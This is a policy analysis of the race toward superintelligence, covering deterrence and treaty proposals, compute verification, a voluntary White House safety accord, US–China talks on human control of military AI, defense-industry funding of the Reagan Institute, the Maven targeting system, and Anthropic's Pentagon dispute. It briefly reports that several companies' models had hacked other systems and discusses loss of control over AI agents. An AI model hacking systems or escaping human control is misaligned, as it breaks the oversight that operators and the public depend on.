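In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Countries want to win it because they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. But if their rivals expect the same, whichever country is behind has a reason to attack before the other finishes. Hurrying also makes it more likely that people will lose control of the system. And if the United States won and kept control, the few people in charge of the system might have enough power to end American democracy.

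Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. Each side would prefer that both hold back, as long as it could be sure the other was doing so. In the worked example, this holds when *v* is above 0.36, because neither side then gains by abandoning mutual caution. The practical problem is then how to assure each side that the other is holding back.

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is strongest against people who think superintelligence is close and would be decisive. The Reagan Institute's report card is about drones, factories and purchasing rules, and its contributors could accept most of the paper and still want better AI on the battlefield. It would be harder for them to accept that much and also support an all-out national effort to build superintelligence first.

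In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence instead of trust. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to lead Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state saw a rival about to dominate through AI, it would sabotage the rival's project. It could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model, and end with missile strikes on data centers. If both sides know this, neither has much to gain from racing for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

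The Institute would recognize much of this, including the call for more domestic production of chips and drones. But the proposed deterrent threatens any country that seeks an unchallengeable lead, including the United States, where some hawks want one. It also requires each side to judge how close the other is to such a lead. A government could miss a breakthrough in software, or mistake an ordinary data center for a bid for dominance and attack it. Burying data centers to protect them would look threatening to the other side, much as Reagan's missile shield did to Moscow.

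The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that has long warned about superintelligence, wants to stop the race to build it. Its draft treaty of November 2025 proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Owners of more than about 16 top-end chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, until people knew how to build it safely. MIRI accepts that this would hurt industry and financial markets, but thinks racing would be worse. Governments would have to give up a great deal to prevent a danger that many of them doubt.

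Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a democratic lead partly to buy time. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead, limit its rivals' access to chips and offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperate. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argued that such a lead could give researchers time to learn how AI systems work internally before the most powerful ones arrive. This resembles the case in the Oxford model where a leader far ahead has room to be careful.

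Amodei's plan is difficult because the leader has to slow down at some point. American companies are racing each other as well as China, so a national lead does not give any one of them room to pause, and Gan's model suggests that a company pausing alone would achieve little. The American lead of about seven months would also be short for solving a research problem that has been open for years. The plan therefore probably needs a domestic rule that makes all the American companies slow down together.

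### The hawkish reply

Many hawks accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but draw the opposite conclusion. Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, a report for the think tank CNAS, warns that AI agents could get out of control, as Russia's NotPetya cyberattack did in 2017 when it spread back to Russia. He thinks superpower cooperation is badly needed but very unlikely. In his view, China's poor safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk, so spreading American AI around the world may do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing.

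Drexel also thinks rough equality with an uncooperative China would start a race to the bottom in standards. The Oxford model partly supports this, since its leader takes the most risk when the follower is close. But he treats the race as unavoidable, with "no better feasible alternatives", which is the point in dispute. The July incident happened at an American company, which makes it less obvious that Chinese carelessness is the main danger. He still wants Washington to keep working on norms for military AI and nuclear command and, more quietly, on AI safety.

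Hawks also object that China might sign an agreement and keep training models in secret. They argue that models are harder to verify than missiles, which an inspector can count, because a finished model is a file that someone can copy onto a few drives. They add that Reagan secured the INF Treaty only after he had put American missiles in Europe, so the United States should build its strength before it talks.

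Reagan's approach of building up arms and then negotiating fits AI imperfectly. The United States and the Soviet Union could destroy their missiles and end up roughly where they had started, but nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to train a better model. If a dangerous AI system emerges during the buildup, the talks will come too late. Still, the hawks are right that a government with nothing to offer or withhold will struggle to get any agreement.

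### Checking an agreement on AI

Software is hard to inspect, so most verification proposals focus on computing power, which governments can track much more easily. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips. Few companies design them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images.

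Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what chips are being used for, which their location alone doesn't reveal. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and they would repeat parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. A large run occupies so many chips for so long that inspectors would need to check only a sample of them. No two rival states have tried the method, which would require changes to the chips' built-in software and a way to check a model without stealing its secrets.

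Cheating would also get easier over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after four years a developer could stay under a fixed limit and train a model that would originally have needed 64 times as much computing power. MIRI's draft bans some research for this reason, but a few people with a new idea would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a data center.

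China's own chip industry could make verification harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy, as they tried to build their own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought they were many years behind. If they catch up, outsiders will lose an easy way to count China's chips, so verification may be simpler now than later.

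Other countries matter as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few have the computing power to compete at the frontier, but more could as training gets cheaper.

The technology can probably support a limit on very large training runs in known data centers, with some risk of cheating, but it cannot yet establish that nobody is working on superintelligence. Politics is at least as large an obstacle as the technology. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation argued for the "rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

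### What Washington, Beijing and the companies have agreed

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In official use, the new term covers ordinary AI as well as the superhuman kind that safety researchers mean by it, so an American official who talks about controlling "super intelligence" may mean a targeting program.

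The same day, the chip company Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) joined Trump in signing a voluntary safety pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack other systems, which several signatories' models had recently done.

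The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Outside audits could catch some failures, including ones like OpenAI's in July. But the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, it does not slow the race, because each company gains as much from hurrying as before.

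The understanding between the United States and China is even less detailed. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once, more narrowly, as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work. On Bessent's account, both presidents are committed to a principle, but there is no published procedure for checking whether either follows it.

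The principle has some value. It builds on a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and it could give officers on both sides a reason to refuse a fully automatic system. But a human who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is also "involved", and a foreign government could hardly distinguish that from careful human review. The understanding doesn't restrict the development of more capable AI, and Bessent said in the same interview that American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they could put the understanding in writing.

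## Objections to the advocates of a defense technology race

Someone who thinks arms control for AI is hopeless can still distrust the people calling for a defense technology race, because many of them would profit from it. Some critics also think talking about a race with China helps start one, and that armed forces are using AI in war faster than anyone is setting limits on it.

### Who advises and funds the Institute

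The Reagan Institute names the 24 advisers to its 2026 report card. Eleven work for defense and technology companies, including Palantir, Anduril, Boeing and the drone maker AeroVironment, and six work for investment funds. One of the investors, Joe Lonsdale of the venture capital firm 8VC, co-founded Palantir. The Reagan Foundation, which runs the Institute, also lists him as a trustee in its *Board of Trustees*.

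Several of these companies are donors. The Reagan Institute's undated list *Our Supporters* names Palantir, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and Microsoft among its "major partners". It lists McKinsey, which supplied the report card's facts, as a "multi-year partner". Sludge's *Palantir Gives Millions to Reagan Library as Its Defense Contracts Skyrocket* (2025) reported that Palantir had given the Foundation more than $5 million since 2023. A Palantir counselor also advises on the Institute's defense poll, according to the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026).

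The December forum brings these companies together with the people who write the defense budget. The Reagan Foundation's *Reagan National Defense Forum Announces Featured Member of Congress and Industry Participants* (2025) listed more than 30 members of Congress for the 2025 forum, along with the chief executives of Lockheed Martin, RTX and Northrop Grumman. It also listed Palantir's head of defense, Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China until he left Congress in 2024.

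The report card calls the federal budget "misaligned" because defense technology companies get less than 1 percent of Pentagon contract dollars. Those contracts came to $506 billion in fiscal 2025, so each extra percentage point would be worth about $5 billion a year. The fifteen companies in the Institute's count now receive less than that altogether. They include Palantir, Anduril and Hadrian, which each have someone on the advisory board. The report card also urges the Pentagon and Congress to track their budgets with "interoperable commercial software platforms". Govini, whose chief executive is another adviser, sells software for that kind of work.

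*Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, a June 2024 brief by Michael Brenes and William Hartung, criticizes venture capital firms and their allies in government, not the Reagan Institute. Its publisher, the Quincy Institute, is a think tank that favors military restraint. Brenes and Hartung mainly fear that investors seeking quick returns will push the Pentagon to buy AI weapons before anyone has tested them properly. Retired officers who join venture funds don't count as lobbyists, so they are exempt from the usual limits on lobbying their old offices. The amount of money involved is unclear, with press estimates ranging from $6 billion a year to $33 billion in 2022 alone.

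Brenes and Hartung want Congress to close this loophole, make startups disclose their investors, and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress independent technical advice until 1995. They call Rebellion Defense, a startup that was valued at $1 billion two years after its founding and then failed to win the contract it was counting on, a cautionary tale because the government might feel obliged to rescue a similar company that had won large contracts. But Rebellion's investors bore its losses, as venture capital investors are supposed to do.

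The Institute's proposed purchase commitments would move some of that risk to taxpayers, because the government might find after several years that it no longer needed what it had promised to buy. But Raymond and Berkenstock explain in *Mobilize the Modern Defense Industrial Base*, a Hoover Institution report, that young defense companies need promises of future contracts more than research grants, because those promises persuade investors to fund them again.

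Defenders of the Institute can point out that it publishes its advisers' names, and that two of them come from MIT and the Association of American Universities. Weapons makers also know things about procurement that outsiders don't. The donors have conflicting interests, since money that moved to Anduril might come from Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A claim can also be true even if the person making it profits from it. The finding that major programs take nearly twelve years comes from the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog that doesn't sell anything to the Pentagon.

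The conflict of interest matters more where readers have to rely on the Institute's judgment, as with grades that follow no published formula. It may also affect which questions come up. None of the 24 advisers is listed with a job in arms control or AI safety.

Brenes and Hartung cite the poor record of American drones in Ukraine as a reason to test more before buying, while the Institute cites it as a reason to modernize faster. These views are easier to reconcile than they sound. The Institute complains in its report card that American companies have no formal way to get combat data from Ukraine, and collecting such data would be a form of testing.

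### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence. He thinks Americans may cause such a race by acting as though it were already under way. He is criticizing a view common in Washington and Silicon Valley, not the Reagan Institute in particular.

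Even if Chinese leaders mainly want AI to make their factories more productive, they would have a reason to start a superintelligence program once they heard American officials describe the technology as a decisive weapon that the United States must build first. In November 2024, for example, the congressional commission on China's economy and security called for a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. If China then started its own program, Americans would feel that they had been right all along. Words alone can set off the security dilemma in this way. Trump's order that federal agencies call all AI "super intelligence" adds to the danger, because a Chinese analyst could mistake a Pentagon chatbot for a decisive weapon.

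Beijing's published plans mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. The 2017 national AI strategy set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but it was largely about industry and research. The August 2025 "AI Plus" plan is about getting AI into use, and it targets more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Chinese labs also spend far less on computing power than American ones.

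There is also contrary evidence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has said his goal is artificial general intelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate aim. These are companies rather than the state, but the American push for superintelligence also comes mainly from companies. The low spending is ambiguous because export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy. A government that had decided to build a decisive weapon also might not announce it.

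China is clearly competing with the United States in AI, but the evidence that its government is racing for superintelligence is thin. The Institute's report card depends only on the claim that China is competing, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection weakens calls for a new Manhattan Project much more than it weakens the report card. Hawks can also reply that Beijing published its 2017 strategy well before most of the American race talk, so less of that talk from Washington would not have stopped China from competing. They are probably right, but that leaves open whether less of it could still keep China from making superintelligence a national goal.

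### How the public responds to China

Talk of a race might also win over voters at home to military AI. The Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) offers some evidence. Its pollsters interviewed 2,507 adults in October and November 2025. They asked half of them whether putting more AI into military systems was a good idea, first without comment and then again after each of two statements.

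| What people had just heard | Good idea, 2023 | Good idea, 2025 | Bad idea, 2025 | Too soon to say, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 20% | 27% | 24% | 47% |
| Military experts say AI can give an advantage over China | 29% | 38% | 20% | 39% |
| US policy often requires safeguards, such as human oversight | 28% | 39% | 21% | 38% |

*2025 Annual Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation & Institute National Defense Survey*, the pollsters' memo (Anderson, Shaw and Classen, 2025), reports that supporters and opponents were about level at the start, and that the largest group was undecided. The margin of error was 2.77 points. Mentioning China raised support by 11 points, mostly among people who had been undecided. Opinions did not change when people then learned about safeguards.

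Everyone had already heard the argument about China before the statement about safeguards, so the poll cannot show what the safeguards statement would have done by itself. It might have raised support from 27 percent by just as much as the China argument did. The poll therefore doesn't show that people don't care about safeguards. To measure the effects separately, the pollsters would have to give each statement to a different group.

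Gallup found a similar effect in 2025 when it asked about autonomous weapons. More Americans opposed than supported developing them, but a small majority was in favor if other countries developed them first. Fear of a rival evidently makes military AI more popular. That is consistent with the worry about race rhetoric, but also with people responding sensibly to a real threat.

This fear has limits. Shaw, Anderson and Classen (2026), in *Results from the Reagan Institute Summer Survey*, found that 45 percent of Americans were extremely concerned about China developing better AI, fewer than the 55 percent who were extremely concerned about the Chinese government buying American land. In the same survey, 48 percent supported and 44 percent opposed a trade deal that would ease limits on selling China technology with possible military uses in return for rare earth minerals and farm purchases.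 Seven months earlier, 65 percent had supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips. The two questions differ too much to show that people changed their minds, but support for limits seems weaker when easing them would bring something in return.

The Institute polled again in November 2026, just after the midterm elections. The share of Americans naming China as the greatest threat had fallen from 48 to 36 percent in a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy*. The Institute's overview of the results covers defense spending, missile defense and Taiwan but does not mention AI.

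Voters may also support an agreement with China if it is presented as a victory. In a May poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, 77 percent of Republican voters supported Trump negotiating AI rules with Beijing. But the question described him forcing China to accept American rules, with America setting the global standard, so it is hard to know how many of these voters would accept a treaty that also restricted the United States.

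### Maven and the school in Minab

The worry that AI weapons are advancing faster than the limits on them became much more concrete in 2026. Maven began as a Pentagon project to find targets in drone video. Google worked on it at first, but after thousands of employees protested in 2018, the company announced that it would not renew its contract. Palantir now supplies the Maven system, which brings together satellite images, video and other intelligence, marks possible targets and helps officers plan strikes.

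Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is not yet known whether Maven suggested the school as a target, what the officers who approved the strike saw, or whether they would have made the same mistake without AI. They could have, since American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and Washington blamed outdated maps.

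AI clearly changes the pace of targeting. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and if 1 percent were wrong, there would be ten mistaken strikes a day. Giving each target an hour of human checking would require about 42 people on duty around the clock, which a large military can certainly manage. But a commander who bought the system to save time and staff will be tempted to check less.

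Supporters of faster adoption answer that delay also kills people, because soldiers die when their drones don't work and less precise weapons can kill more civilians. Brenes and Hartung themselves cite an official study of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that coalition aircraft dropped an average of 44 tons of unguided bombs and 11 tons of guided ones for each target they destroyed. AI that found targets more accurately could save many lives. This is a good argument for AI that has proved more accurate, and a public account of what happened in Minab would help people judge whether Maven has proved more accurate.

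Supporters also say American policy keeps humans responsible. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it does not require a person to approve every strike, and what counts as appropriate depends on the situation.

Most Americans want a stricter rule. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 73 percent of 2,200 adults surveyed in March supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force by an AI-powered system. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reported that 79 percent wanted a human to always make the final decision, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Such a rule might not have saved the children in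 Minab, since a person may well have approved that strike.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the Minab strike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. A company can hardly correct its model's mistakes if it can't find out how the military used the model.

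Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the court cases in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

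The government's concern is serious because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and no general wants a supplier that might change or withdraw a system during a war. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a company may refuse to sell its product for a job it thinks the product can't do safely. They can add that if American policy already guarantees human judgment, writing that guarantee into a contract should barely constrain the Pentagon. The Pentagon would probably object that a private company would then have a say in what that guarantee means.

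The dispute also complicates the criticism that suppliers are pushing the Pentagon into a reckless race, because here the supplier asked for limits and the government rejected them. In two polls, more respondents sided with Anthropic than with the government. In a poll taken three days before the Iran war began, 47 percent called penalizing the company government overreach and 29 percent thought it necessary for national security, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). In the March survey by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 41 percent wanted the government to negotiate limits with a company that refused such uses, 28 percent wanted to force the company to comply or ban it from doing business in the United States, and 31 percent were not sure.
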